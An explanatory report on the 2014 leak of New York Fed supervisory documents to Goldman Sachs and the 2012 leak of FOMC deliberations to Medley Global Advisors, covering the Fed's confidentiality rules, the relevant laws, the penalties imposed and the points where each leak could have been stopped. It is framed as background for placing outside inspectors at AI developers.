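# Leaks of confidential Federal Reserve information and what they imply for inspectors at AI developers

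## What does the Federal Reserve keep confidential, and who may see it?

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, holds two large bodies of confidential information. Its examiners know which banks are weak, and its policymakers know before the public does where interest rates are likely to go. Both kinds of information have leaked. In 2012 details of the Fed's private deliberations on monetary policy reached Medley Global Advisors, an outside research firm that sold policy intelligence to investors. In 2014 an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed confidential bank examination documents to a former colleague who had gone to work for Goldman Sachs. The documents were about another bank, which Goldman was advising.

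The leaks are relevant to proposals to place outside inspectors at companies that develop AI. These inspectors would read confidential material for months or years and eventually take other jobs. Bank examiners have worked this way for decades, so their record is a natural place to look for what can go wrong.

### The Board, the Reserve Banks and the FOMC

The Board of Governors is a federal agency in Washington with seven members. Twelve regional Reserve Banks, including New York and Richmond, do much of the Federal Reserve's daily work. The Board is responsible for supervising bank holding companies and many state-chartered banks, but it delegates supervision of each institution to the Reserve Bank of its district. Both the Board and the Reserve Banks therefore collect confidential information about banks, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's (OIG) *2025 Audit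 of the Board’s Information Security Program* (2025). The OIG is the watchdog for the Board and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) decides interest rate policy. Under its *Federal Open Market Committee Rules and Authorizations* (2025), its members are the seven governors and five Reserve Bank representatives elected each year by the banks' boards of directors. The Reserve Bank presidents who have no vote that year also attend the meetings and hear everything the voting members hear.

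### Secrets about banks

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) is information the Fed creates or obtains when it supervises, investigates or takes enforcement action against a bank. It includes examination reports, supervisory ratings and non-public information that banks give the Fed.

After reviewing a bank's books and controls, examiners write a report on which loans they doubt the bank will recover, whether it has enough capital and cash to survive a bad year, how well its managers understand its risks, and what the managers must fix. The examiners also summarize their findings in a numerical rating. Under CAMELS, which US regulators have used for decades, they score a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest), and give an overall score on the same scale. Large holding companies are rated under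 a separate system. A poor rating can delay a merger, and it raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance.

The examined bank receives the final report but does not see the examiners' drafts or internal discussions. If its managers saw those early, they could prepare their answers or fix a problem before the examiners recorded it. Consultants who knew what worried the examiners could give the bank advice that seemed unusually perceptive, and the bank might not ask how they knew. A rival could use the same material to decide what to bid for the bank or which of its customers to approach, and an investor could sell the bank's shares before its troubles became public.

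The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General warned in its 2025 audit that disclosing confidential supervisory information (CSI) may harm regulators, banks, consumers and the financial system. Depositors who hear of a bad rating may withdraw their money from a bank that would otherwise have recovered, and bankers who expect leaks have a reason to tell examiners as little as they can. In June 2025, major financial trade associations wrote to the Treasury secretary with concerns about how regulators safeguard CSI and urged that agencies meet security standards comparable to those for banks.

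Confidential supervisory information (CSI) has no sensitivity label of its own. Staff mark it with the same general grades the Board uses for other sensitive documents. Board officials told the Office of Inspector General (OIG) that they had considered a dedicated label but had not adopted one because it would require defining several tiers and training staff to use them. If a document goes missing, an investigator therefore cannot tell from the label alone that it concerns a bank.

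### Secrets about interest rates

FOMC information covers the views members express at meetings, their reasons, their votes and the staff's forecasts. It includes oral briefings as well as written material. The Program for Security of FOMC Information (FOMC, 2026), which the committee reaffirmed in January, sorts this material into three classes. The "Tealbook" in the table below is the briefing book that Board staff prepare for the committee.

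| Class | What it generally covers | Examples | Who may see it at a Reserve Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I | Policymakers' own input | Draft minutes, recordings and transcripts, policy options in Tealbook B, notes of who held which view | President, first vice president, seven others and a few office support staff |
| Class II | Board staff forecasts and information on market operations | Tealbook A, reports on the Fed's dealings in bonds and currencies | President, first vice president, eleven others and a few office support staff |
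| Class III | Less sensitive background | Tealbook data sheets, meeting agendas | No fixed number |

The caps do not apply to the New York Fed, which carries out the committee's market trades, or to the relevant part of the Reserve Bank that serves as its backup. Class II papers drop to the less sensitive Class III six months after the meeting, and the policy options in Tealbook B drop from Class I to Class III after a year. The committee generally publishes its documents after about five years, redacting anything still sensitive.

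Advance notice of this material is worth money because of the way bonds work. A bond pays fixed sums, so its price falls when market interest rates rise and climbs when they fall. To a good approximation:

percentage change in price ≈ −duration × change in yield

Duration measures, in years, how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. A ten-year Treasury note has a duration of roughly 8, so if news from the Fed pushes the ten-year yield down by 0.05 of a percentage point, the note's price rises by about 0.4 percent. On a $100 million holding, that is a gain of about $400,000. Traders usually borrow most of the money for such a position or use futures contracts, so the percentage gain on their own capital can be many times larger.

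Advance knowledge of a rate decision is profitable only if the decision surprises the market. If the whole market expects a rate cut, a trader who knows for certain that it is coming earns very little. When opinion is divided, a lead of one day is close to ideal, because it is ample time to build a position and short enough that other news will probably not move prices more than the decision does.

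Confidential information about a meeting remains valuable after the committee announces its decision. The committee publishes the minutes three weeks later, and until then outsiders can only guess how close the members came to a different decision, or what they might do next. Someone who knows how the discussion went can trade on the difference between the minutes and the market's guess.

The committee also has a policy on staff contacts with outsiders, which matters a good deal for the Medley case. It adopted the policy in June 2011, the year before that leak. Under the current version (FOMC, 2026), staff may not characterise the discussion at a meeting beyond what the published minutes contain, or give outsiders information they might profit from unless it is already widely available. Staff must also try not to give any profit-making firm "a prestige advantage over its competitors". They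 may not meet privately with a firm's selected clients to discuss monetary policy, but they may gather information from bankers in private, with two Fed employees in the room when practical. During the blackout period, which runs from the second Saturday before each meeting until the end of the day after it, staff do not discuss the outlook for policy with the public, apart from a few exceptions. The rules still allow contact with markets because the Fed needs to hear what traders and bankers think, so its staff spend a lot of time talking to the people who would gain most from a slip.

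### Who has access

The best count comes from the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Can Strengthen Its Process to Monitor and Mitigate International Travel* (2026). In January 2026, 39 percent of the Board's workforce could see Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) information and 56 percent could see confidential supervisory information (CSI). Some can see both, so the share who can see at least one is between 56 and 95 percent.

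These figures cover only the Board and leave out the Reserve Banks, where both of the people at the centre of the later chapters' main cases worked or had worked. They also include everyone eligible for any class of FOMC information. The share who can open Class I papers must be smaller, but the OIG did not report that share.

Under the FOMC's 2025 rules, employees are eligible to see confidential FOMC information only if they need to know it, have passed a background investigation, have promised to follow the handling rules, and meet a citizenship requirement. Foreign citizens can qualify if they declare that they intend to become US citizens, but those who are not permanent residents must also not come from a country on a State Department list that includes China, Russia and Iran.

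Confidential supervisory information (CSI) can be shared more widely than Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) information. Contractors generally cannot see FOMC information, and employees must have been hired for at least 90 days to see it. The Board's director of supervision may authorise outsiders to see CSI. Staff on loan from foreign central banks or regulators may see the less restricted grades of CSI for up to 18 months, after a fingerprint check, a credit check and a signed non-disclosure agreement. The supervised bank also holds a copy of its own report.

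### Why most of it is not "classified"

Class I papers are marked "Restricted Controlled", an internal Fed label rather than a national security classification. Some FOMC documents contain classified information, but the great bulk of FOMC information and CSI is legally unclassified, even when it would be valuable to traders.

Only about 12 percent of the Board's staff hold security clearances. Given the shares above, at least two-thirds of the staff who can see FOMC information and more than three-quarters of those who can see CSI have no clearance. They have passed a background investigation, but they do not have the continuing duties that come with a clearance. Clearance holders must report personal trips abroad before they leave and take training on insider threats, meaning the harm that people with authorised access can do.

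Monitoring is also divided between classified and unclassified information. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (OIG) report *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (2026), the Board runs an accredited insider threat programme for classified information, while three other programmes cover various kinds of unclassified information. One reason is that a 2011 executive order required federal agencies to protect classified material against insiders, whereas the government only advises agencies to consider doing the same for sensitive unclassified material. The OIG thinks the Board has done too little to protect this unclassified material from insiders, for reasons that concern the Fed's ability to detect leaks.

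### What the law forbids

Because the material is mostly unclassified, a patchwork of laws protects it. The starting point for CSI is the Board's own regulation, part 261 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations. CSI remains the Board's property no matter who holds it. A bank may share its examination report with its own directors, officers and employees when they need it for their work, and on certain conditions with outside lawyers, auditors and other contractors. The bank needs the Board's permission to share it with anyone else.

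Two criminal statutes back the regulation. Section 641 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to steal, or to convey without authority, any record or "thing of value" belonging to the United States. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or one year if the property is worth $1,000 or less. The section applies to anyone, including a person who knowingly receives the stolen property and keeps it for their own use or gain. The narrower Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the same title, punishes federal officers and employees who disclose, without legal authority, business secrets they learned through their work, such as a firm's operations, profits or losses. Offenders lose their jobs and face up to a year in prison. Reserve Bank employees work for their own bank rather than a federal agency, so it is debatable whether section 1905 covers them.

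The Trade Secrets Act and section 641 both apply more clearly to a stolen examination report than to a conversation about interest rates. The Trade Secrets Act protects information about firms and persons, which doesn't include a committee member's views. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's confidential plans for a new regulation were not a "thing of value" that someone could steal under section 641. An unannounced decision on interest rates seems very similar to those plans.

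The FOMC therefore relies more on its internal rules to deal with leaks. Anyone in the system who learns of a possible breach should alert the committee's secretariat, and the committee's secretary or general counsel must refer all material incidents to the inspector general. The Chair decides how to discipline Board staff, a Reserve Bank president decides for that bank's staff, and the committee itself decides for its participants. People who leave the Fed must hand over their documents and keep confidential information secret for as long as it remains confidential. Separate rules limit which jobs some departing examiners may take.

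Motives for leaking vary more than these rules might suggest. A person who leaks for gain trades a secret for money, a job or standing with an employer. Careless confirmation happens when an official lets someone who already has part of the story know that it is right. Espionage is disclosure to a foreign government. For example, a Board employee gave FOMC material to Chinese intelligence officers who, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General, had posed as students. A whistleblower discloses information to expose wrongdoing, usually to someone with the power to act on it, such as an inspector general or a member of Congress.

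## How did New York Fed documents reach Goldman Sachs in 2014?

Rohit Bansal examined banks for the New York Fed until March 2014 and started work at Goldman Sachs on 21 July. Over the next two months, he obtained confidential documents from Jason Gross, a friend who still worked at the New York Fed. Bansal shared them with colleagues at Goldman, who used some of the material in pitches to banks. The leak ended on 26 September, when a Goldman partner opened an attachment from Bansal and asked where it had come from.

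The most complete account is OFIA's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), a ruling by administrative law judge Jennifer Whang in the Fed's later case against Bansal's superior, Joseph Jiampietro. OFIA, the Office of Financial Institution Adjudication, supplies judges for the banking regulators' enforcement cases. Whang relied mainly on facts that both sides accepted and gave no weight to Bansal's own testimony. The Fed alleged considerably more than she found, and Jiampietro denied many of its allegations.

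### From examiner to banker

Bansal had been an examiner at the New York Fed for about seven years, since 2007, according to Courthouse News. American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case* reported that the banks he supervised included a mid-sized New York bank that was also a Goldman client. The Fed's papers call it Bank A. Bansal had been its lead examiner and had run a special examination of how it managed risk across its whole business.

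Bansal applied to Goldman in April 2014. Jiampietro, a managing director in the group that advised banks, was Goldman's lead banker for Bank A and was helping it think through a possible merger. He had once worked for a regulator, as a senior adviser to the chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). He thought Bansal's knowledge of supervision would help clients with their merger applications. The charges accompanying the Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist* describe at least three meetings between the two men during the hiring process, and calls and emails in which Jiampietro advised Bansal on how to handle his interviews.

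Whang found credible evidence that Bansal had a history of misconduct and dishonesty as an examiner. By all accounts neither Jiampietro nor Goldman knew of it. The parties disagreed about whether Bansal had resigned or the New York Fed had dismissed him for poor performance, and Whang did not need to decide which.

When Bansal left the New York Fed, he signed a form that barred him for one year from knowingly accepting pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant for Bank A or its holding company. The restriction ran until 1 February 2015 (Hamblin, 2015, *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million*). *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in 'revolving-door' case* (Inquirer Business, 2015) reported that Goldman knew about the restriction because the New York Fed's ethics office had given notice of it.

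Goldman's outside lawyers read the form narrowly, as barring Bansal from dealing directly with Bank A but letting him work on its affairs inside Goldman. The wording gives this reading some support, since Goldman would pay his salary and Bank A would not. But a bank that hires advisers is paying for their analysis, whoever presents it, and an examiner's inside knowledge is just as useful even if he never deals with the bank directly. New York's regulator treated the assignment as a breach.

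Bank A may not have known that Bansal was involved. According to the Fed's lawyers, several of its executives had a poor opinion of Bansal, and Jiampietro told them that Bansal would not be on the team covering their bank. On Bansal's first day at Goldman, Jiampietro asked him to join an internal call about Bank A.

### What Bansal obtained

Bansal had been Gross's supervisor as well as his friend, according to Newsday. Prosecutors said Gross took confidential information at Bansal's direction between July and September 2014 and sent it to him, NDTV reported. The Fed dates the first transfer in its charges to 24 July, Bansal's fourth day at Goldman.

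The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, later counted about 35 documents leaked on about 20 occasions, according to Hamblin's report of its consent order. Wealth Professional's *Banker sentenced over Fed leak* gives the same figures for what Bansal got from Gross. Gross sent at least some of the material by email, though the figures are sometimes taken to mean 20 meetings.

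Gross may not have been the only source. When a colleague questioned the last of the documents, Bansal replied that he had it from his own time at the Fed, and the Fed alleged that he had kept material from his old job. If so, he took some of the documents from the Fed himself, before Goldman could supervise him.

Whang's ruling describes six kinds of material:

| Material | What it contained | What happened at Goldman |
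|---|---|---|
| Draft framework on enterprise-wide risk | The Fed's unpublished method for examining how a bank manages risk across its whole business | Bansal emailed parts of it to Jiampietro on 18 August, and some went into client presentations |
| 2013 survey on model risk | What examiners first looked for in banks' control of their financial models | Bansal emailed it on 19 August, and some went into a client presentation |
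| Stress-test survey | Results of a Fed survey on how banks test themselves against a severe downturn | Bansal emailed it on 19 August; the Fed did not claim before Whang that it reached clients |
| Papers on Bank A | Examination reports, examiners' assessments, letters opening an examination, non-public enforcement actions | Bansal gave paper copies to Jiampietro, who kept them in a pile on his desk |
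| Bank A's management rating | Advance word that regulators would not raise it | Bansal told Jiampietro on 23 September, and Jiampietro told others |
| Asset ratio analysis | Confidential analysis of a bank that was not a Goldman client | Bansal emailed it to colleagues on 26 September, which exposed him |

### Selling the examiners' methods

In July 2014 Jiampietro's group had begun a drive to sell banks regulatory advice on enterprise-wide risk, model risk and stress testing. According to the Fed, Bansal spent part of his first week drafting slides on the first two.

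The draft framework set out what examiners request from a bank, the programme of work they follow and the standard they use to judge the answers. A bank that had this in advance could prepare for the examination. The Fed was still testing the framework in pilot examinations and had published nothing on it, so Goldman's competitors had little information about it. Jiampietro testified that the framework interested him because he knew of no formal rules on the subject.

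On 18 August, Bansal emailed Jiampietro parts of the framework. He called the material "highly confidential", said he had worked on it within the Federal Reserve System, and asked Jiampietro not to distribute it. Jiampietro replied that he wouldn't, and that he would review it on a flight to Washington the next day. He later said he never opened the attachments, which were marked "Restricted-FR" or "Internal-FR" on every page.

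The two surveys followed on 19 August. Three minutes after the model-risk survey arrived, Jiampietro told Bansal to use it "as a guide" for a presentation to another bank, called Bank B. Jiampietro maintained that he had read only the subject line, which did not indicate that the survey was confidential. Whang left open whether he had read the survey itself.

Goldman gave the presentation to Bank B on 21 August. The slides contained passages copied or paraphrased from the framework and the survey, and Jiampietro had approved a draft. According to the Fed, the same material appeared in at least four other presentations that Jiampietro oversaw. One of them was on 12 August, before the emails, so Bansal seems to have put Fed material into slides before he sent any to Jiampietro.

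Copying the material into slides also removed its markings. Whang accepted that a manager who reviewed such slides would not have broken the rule on confidential supervisory information (CSI) if he had not asked for the material and could not reasonably have recognised it. A client would have been even less able to tell whether the material came from a banker's general experience or from the Fed's files.

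### Bank A's rating

Bank A's merger would have taken it past $50 billion in assets, where stricter regulation began. Its existing CAMELS rating for management could hinder approval, so Jiampietro and the bank decided to wait until regulators delivered the new ratings at a meeting on 24 September. Bansal thought the bank's only chance of a better rating was to meet the regulators before then and show them its improvements. Jiampietro passed this advice to the bank's chief financial officer, who did not follow it.

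On the evening of 23 September, Bansal had dinner with former colleagues from the New York Fed. Afterwards he emailed Jiampietro that the management rating would apparently not go up. The two spoke by phone from 10:40 to 10:50 pm. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro called Bank A's chief financial officer, and they spoke for 61 minutes.

Jiampietro denied telling the officer what he had just learned. Whang did not believe him, though her only evidence was the timing of their calls, and she had no record of what they said. He admitted sharing the news with colleagues at Goldman the next day, on a call to prepare for a meeting with Bank A's chief executive. That disclosure alone violated the regulation, which has no exception for co-workers.

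Goldman learned Bank A's rating less than a day before regulators were due to tell the bank. This gave Goldman's bankers time to plan what to tell the chief executive. The Fed's charges concern this kind of advantage in advising banks and winning their business, and do not allege that anyone traded on the information.

Whang did not identify who had told Bansal the news. That person could have passed it on without a file, and a system that monitored documents leaving the New York Fed would not have detected a remark made at dinner.

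### The email of 26 September

Three days later, during an internal conference call, Bansal emailed the asset ratio analysis to several colleagues, including Scott Romanoff, a Goldman partner and Jiampietro's direct supervisor. Romanoff opened the attachment, saw that the bank was not a Goldman client, and asked Bansal where he had got the analysis. Bansal said it was company information from his time at the Fed. Romanoff reported him to Goldman's legal and compliance departments.

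The file probably drew attention partly because it concerned a bank that had never hired Goldman and so was unlikely to have supplied it. Client banks had been giving Goldman's bankers supervisory information for years, often without the permission they needed, so another confidential document about a client might have passed without comment.

Goldman's investigators interviewed Bansal and Jiampietro. Jiampietro told them that he had paper documents from Bansal in his office, and they found them on his desk. He said that Bansal had asked him to read the documents when he had time, but that he had never read them. Goldman dismissed both men on 3 October, a week after the email.

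Goldman also reported the matter to the New York Fed and other authorities. The New York Fed dismissed Gross that month and referred the case to federal prosecutors, according to the Federal Reserve Board (2015).

### The penalties

The state regulator acted first, because the stolen material included its own confidential information as well as the Fed's. On 28 October 2015 Goldman agreed to pay it $50 million. The regulator cited Bansal's theft, Jiampietro's receipt of the stolen material, management's failure to supervise Bansal, and inadequate policies on confidential supervisory information. Goldman admitted that it had failed to supervise Bansal. According to Hamblin, it also admitted that it lacked adequate policies on the restrictions that apply to former government employees.

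For three years, Goldman could not accept new work that required the department to release confidential information to it. It could still advise banks on work that needed no such release.

A week later, Gross and Bansal each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour count of stealing government property under section 641, Gross on 4 November and Bansal on 5 November. Because the charge was a misdemeanour, neither faced more than a year in prison. The Fed also barred Bansal from the banking industry for life on 5 November. Gross's plea agreement barred him from taking part in the affairs of any insured bank.

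Neither man went to prison. Gross was sentenced on 16 March 2016, according to *Ex-Fed Staffer Dodges Jail After Leaking Docs To Goldman* (Kass, 2016). *Fed Employee Gets Measly $2K Fine For Stealing Secrets* (Bernish, 2016) reported that he received a year's probation, 200 hours of community service and a $2,000 fine. Six days later the same judge, Gabriel Gorenstein, gave Bansal two years' probation, 300 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for prison. In June the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) barred Bansal from the securities industry, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*.

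The judge, Gorenstein, treated Bansal as the more serious offender because Bansal had directed the theft. Bansal had wanted to impress his bosses, according to AP's *Ex-Goldman Sachs worker gets no prison time in NY theft case*, and Gorenstein thought that Bansal's lost career and shaming on the internet would deter others. Gorenstein called the motive "selfish" but the documents "innocuous", according to Wealth Professional's *Two years' probation after man's reputation was "trashed on the internet"*.

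"Innocuous" is a fair description of a survey form, but less so of a bank's unreleased rating. The Fed's expert in the Jiampietro case was more worried that bankers would become less candid with examiners than about any one document, and Whang accepted that argument. The argument does not depend on what these papers contained, which may be why the regulators took the case more seriously than the criminal court did.

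The Fed fined Goldman $36.3 million on 2 August 2016. Besides the theft, it found that senior managers had held confidential supervisory information without authority, that staff had used it in presentations to solicit business, and that Goldman had not monitored email for it. The Fed's order required Goldman to set up such monitoring, train staff at least once a year, make the documents inaccessible on its systems, and promise never to rehire anyone who was disciplined and left the firm over the affair. The Fed lifted the order on 18 November 2021 (Federal Reserve Board, 2021).

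The two fines come to $86.3 million, and Goldman had spent more than $7 million on lawyers and other costs by the time of Whang's ruling. Goldman's fines were much larger than those on Gross and Bansal, partly because the regulators were punishing the bank for its own weak controls as well as for the theft.

### The case against Joseph Jiampietro

Also on 2 August 2016, the Fed began proceedings to ban Jiampietro from banking for life and fine him $337,500. The Fed alleged that he had asked Bansal to obtain the draft framework, the papers on Bank A and the early news of its rating, and that he and Bansal had used the framework in at least five pitches. It also alleged that he had been receiving and using confidential supervisory information from client banks since 2012, well before Bansal arrived.

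The Fed also argued that Jiampietro had a motive. His review for 2013 had placed him in the bottom tenth of Goldman's managing directors, and his managers had told him to bring in more revenue. The same review included a warning not to email regulatory orders around the firm.

Goldman had given a much narrower reason for dismissing him. It said he had "failed to properly escalate", or report, his possession of confidential information that he should not have had. Goldman did not accuse him of asking for the documents or using them.

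Jiampietro denied the Fed's charges from the start. His lawyer, Adam Ford, told Fortune (2016) that Jiampietro had never requested confidential supervisory information from anyone or used it for anyone's benefit. Jiampietro said he had not opened the attachments or looked through the pile. His account had some support from his 2013 review, in which a colleague complained that he rarely looked at material in good time.

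Jiampietro also claimed that he had not known the rules. He said that Goldman had never trained him on confidential supervisory information, and that dozens of colleagues had received it from clients in the ordinary course of their work. Goldman's own lawyers gave this some support when they wrote to the Fed that many employees did not fully understand the legal protections for such information. But in OFIA's *Order Regarding Respondent's Motion in Limine* (2022), Whang refused to admit the lawyers' letters as evidence. She held that Jiampietro could try to prove that he personally had not known the rules, but that other people's conduct could not show his state of mind.

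He could not easily argue that he didn't know the rules. He had signed letters to clients acknowledging that Goldman could not receive confidential supervisory information without a regulator's permission, and he knew from his time at the FDIC that CAMELS ratings were secret.

His most ambitious argument was that the Fed's regulation did not cover the stolen documents, because it referred to information "made available under this section" and the Fed had not made them available to anyone. Whang rejected this because it would have left a person with stolen documents freer to use them than a person who had received them lawfully. She did agree that a person violated the regulation only by using or disclosing confidential information, not by merely receiving it.

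The case took nearly six years. An earlier judge had ruled partly for the Fed in June 2017 and sent the Board a recommended decision that November. By May 2018 the Board still had not acted, and Jiampietro asked a federal court to order it to do so (Jiampietro 2018). The following month the Supreme Court held in *Lucia v. SEC* that the SEC had not properly appointed its administrative judges. In response, the Board set aside the recommended decision and started again with a new judge.

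In December 2021 Whang found that Jiampietro had committed misconduct twice, first by doing nothing about the email of 18 August, which breached his duty of care to Goldman, and then by unlawfully disclosing Bank A's rating in September. She left the rest for a hearing, including whether he had asked Bansal for the documents. To win a ban, the Fed also had to show personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for Goldman's safety and soundness, and it had not yet done so. Her findings so far were consistent with poor judgment or negligence.

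Jiampietro then settled. According to JD Supra, the Fed issued a permanent ban with his consent on 1 April 2022, the last day set aside for the hearing. The Federal Reserve Board (2022) announced the settlement a week later and mentioned no fine. The passage of the order quoted in Reg Report's *Fed bars former Goldman Sachs employee over disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2022) gives the grounds as using and disclosing confidential supervisory information without authority and failing to deal with a subordinate who did the same. Ford told American Banker that after so much time, and given his client's plans, "endless litigation no longer made sense".

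The Fed therefore got its ban, but no surviving ruling decided whether Jiampietro had sent Bansal to fetch the documents. The question came down to Bansal's word against Jiampietro's. The settlement is weak evidence on it, because someone who has fought a case for six years may well accept a ban from an industry he no longer plans to work in.

### Where someone could have stopped the leak

The New York Fed and Goldman could have exchanged more information before Goldman hired Bansal. If the New York Fed knew of his record of dishonesty, a frank reference might have ended his application. But it is unclear what the New York Fed had on file about him in early 2014, so it is hard to say whether this would have made a difference.

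Goldman had a clearer opportunity to limit the leaks when it assigned Bansal his work. If it had kept him off all work for Bank A, he would have had much less reason to collect the bank's examination papers or ask about its rating. But keeping a former examiner away from one bank doesn't restrict his use of what he knows about how the Fed examines all of them, so Bansal could still have used the draft framework, which was useful in advising any bank of the right size.

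Gross sent documents for about two months, and the New York Fed dismissed him only after Goldman had discovered the leak. Goldman did not check its email for supervisory documents. A simple search for "Restricted-FR" might well have caught the framework on 18 August, though it would not have caught the paraphrased slides or the tip about the rating.

Jiampietro could have stopped the leak on 18 August. Whang thought a prudent person in Jiampietro's position would have alerted Goldman's legal and compliance departments, or at least asked where the documents came from. A report that day would have come three days before the presentation to Bank B and five weeks before Bansal passed on the rating.

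Other people at Goldman could have alerted compliance on 24 September, when Jiampietro told them about the rating on a call that included Romanoff. The first report to compliance that Whang describes came two days after the call. Jiampietro claimed that his colleagues already knew the rating from lawful sources, but he offered no evidence.

The leaks stopped after Romanoff opened an attachment and asked about it. Goldman acted quickly and told the authorities, but still received two large fines. Bansal had made the leaks easy to discover by emailing a confidential file about an unrelated bank to a partner during a call. If he had kept to writing slides in his own words and passing tips by phone, Romanoff would have had no confidential file to open.

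## How did Fed deliberations reach Medley Global Advisors in 2012, and who leaked them?

No investigator has publicly identified the person who first gave Medley Global Advisors details of the FOMC's September 2012 meeting. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, resigned over the leak in April 2017 after admitting that he had not refused to comment when a Medley analyst raised a confidential policy option with him on the phone. He said she already knew about the option when she called.

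### What Medley sold

Medley sold investors its analysis of what governments and central banks were likely to do. Its clients included hedge funds, institutional investors and asset managers, according to Pacific Standard's *A Leak at the Federal Reserve*, a republished ProPublica investigation. Medley did not work for the Fed. The firm worked "by cultivating relationships with senior policy makers around the globe", according to its website, as quoted by Naked Capitalism (2017), a finance blog very critical of the Fed's handling of the leak.

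A firm like Medley has to tell its clients things they can't read in a newspaper. Its analysts can do this lawfully by talking to many officials, comparing their public remarks and drawing better conclusions than other people. But an official can reveal confidential information in the same conversations, and clients can't easily tell whether they have paid for analysis or a leak.

Fed officials took these meetings mainly to hear what investors expected. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, met with Medley in 2011 and again in June 2012. The Fed defended the meetings by saying that the second took place months before the leaked discussions.

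The committee had already worried about such firms. *Central Banking with Many Voices* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) quotes a long discussion of leaks at the committee's January 2011 meeting. Daniel Tarullo, a Fed governor, complained about people who talked to most of the committee's members and then advertised this to paying clients. He called it "a real problem waiting to explode". The firm he named was Macroeconomic Advisers, not Medley. Yellen chaired the subcommittee that worked on the new rules for outside contacts.

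### From the meeting to the minutes

In 2012 the Fed was trying to lower long-term interest rates by buying bonds, a policy known as quantitative easing. Large purchases raise bond prices, which lowers their yields. Under another programme, Operation Twist, the Fed sold short-term Treasury bonds to buy longer-term ones. Operation Twist was due to end in December, and investors wanted to know what would replace it.

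Burns, who assembled a timeline of the affair for Reuters, gives these dates:

| Date in 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 September | The FOMC meets and announces that it will buy $40 billion of mortgage-backed securities a month. Lacker votes against. |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal publishes a story with confidential details of the committee's discussions. |
| 2 October | Lacker speaks by phone with an analyst at Medley. |
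| 3 October | Medley sends its clients a report called "Fed: December Bound". |
| 4 October | The Fed publishes the minutes of the September meeting. |
| 12 December | The FOMC announces that it will also buy $45 billion of longer-term Treasury bonds a month. |

The analyst was Regina Schleiger. Jon Hilsenrath, a reporter who specialised in the Fed, wrote the Journal's story, which described how Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, had persuaded his colleagues to support the new purchases.

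### What the report gave away

Part of Schleiger's report described minutes that the Fed would release the next afternoon. She wrote that they would show "intense debate" among the participants and refer to a staff paper. investingLive's *Fed launched secret inquiry after Medley report predicting FOMC action* (2014) quotes her forecast that the minutes would describe the labour market as unlikely to improve enough "to stave off new Treasury purchases into 2013".

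Other passages concerned decisions the committee had not yet made. Schleiger wrote that it might vote as early as December to replace Operation Twist with new purchases of about $45 billion of Treasury bonds a month. She also wrote that the Fed's leaders favoured a 6.5 percent unemployment rate as the threshold for considering higher interest rates. The committee adopted both in December, so clients had the information about ten weeks before the public. Pacific Standard found that the minutes of 4 October did not contain the plan for Treasury purchases, although some later reports said they did.

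Anyone could have worked out that the Fed was already buying $45 billion of Treasury bonds a month. In September the committee had announced that its holdings of longer-term securities would grow by about $85 billion a month until the end of the year, according to the New York Fed's *Survey of Primary Dealers*. Subtracting the $40 billion of mortgage-backed securities leaves $45 billion of Treasury bonds. The valuable information was that the Fed's leaders meant to keep up that pace after Operation Twist ended.

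Even that may not have surprised everyone. Before the meeting of 23–24 October, the New York Fed surveyed the large banks and brokers it trades with. Their median forecast for purchases after the December meeting was $45 billion, and so were the lower and upper quartiles. However, the minutes and Medley's report may have influenced their answers, so the survey doesn't show what they thought at the start of the month.

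Fed staff later gave a different reason for playing the report down, saying that "nearly everything" in it had already appeared in the Journal. ProPublica's *What We Still Don't Know About the Fed's Leak Investigation* compared the two texts and disagreed. The Journal's story described how Bernanke had built a majority, while Schleiger's report covered what the committee would do next. The Journal's story didn't include the $45 billion or 6.5 percent figures, or some of her incidental detail, such as Board staff having worked past midnight on the policy options. That detail had no value to a trader, but it suggests that she or her source had spoken to someone close to the work.

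### Did anyone trade on it?

No public evidence shows that a Medley client made money from the report, and investigators have never publicly identified a suspicious trade or named a trader. Clients did have the opportunity, since they had the report about a day before the minutes came out.

Market prices do not help much. Pacific Standard reported that the yield on ten-year Treasury notes rose from 1.62 percent to 1.72 percent by 5 October, the day after the minutes came out. News that the Fed would buy more bonds should have pushed the yield down. At yields that low, a ten-year note has a duration of about 9 years, so a client who read the report and bought such notes before a rise of that size would have lost about 0.9 percent, or $900,000 on $100 million. The government's monthly jobs figures, published on 5 October, showed a surprisingly large fall in unemployment, which probably explains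 much of the rise in the yield.

A client could still have profited in other ways, for example by holding the bonds until December or by betting on the gap between mortgage and Treasury yields. Naked Capitalism's author recalled publishing Fed gossip in late 2007 after drinks with a senior person at Medley. A reader used it, she said, to make a six-figure profit on a bet held into the 2008 financial crisis. She couldn't show that the gossip came from a leak, though, and her contact worked at a lending business with the same founder as Medley Global Advisors. A reader who said he had worked at the research firm insisted that the two were separate.

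### What Lacker admitted

Lacker had announced in January 2017 that he would retire that October, but he left on 4 April. A law firm in Richmond released his statement.

He said that on 2 October 2012 the analyst brought up "an important non-public detail" about one of the policy options participants had considered before the September meeting. He said he should have declined to comment and perhaps ended the call, but he let the interview continue. When he saw the detail in her report the next day, he realised she could have taken his failure to decline to comment as confirmation.

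Lacker admitted that he did not report that the analyst had confidential information, although the committee's rules required him to. He also admitted giving an incomplete account of the call in December 2012, in a questionnaire and in an interview with the Fed's general counsel, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed's Lacker Resigns Over Role in Leaking Secret Info* (2017).

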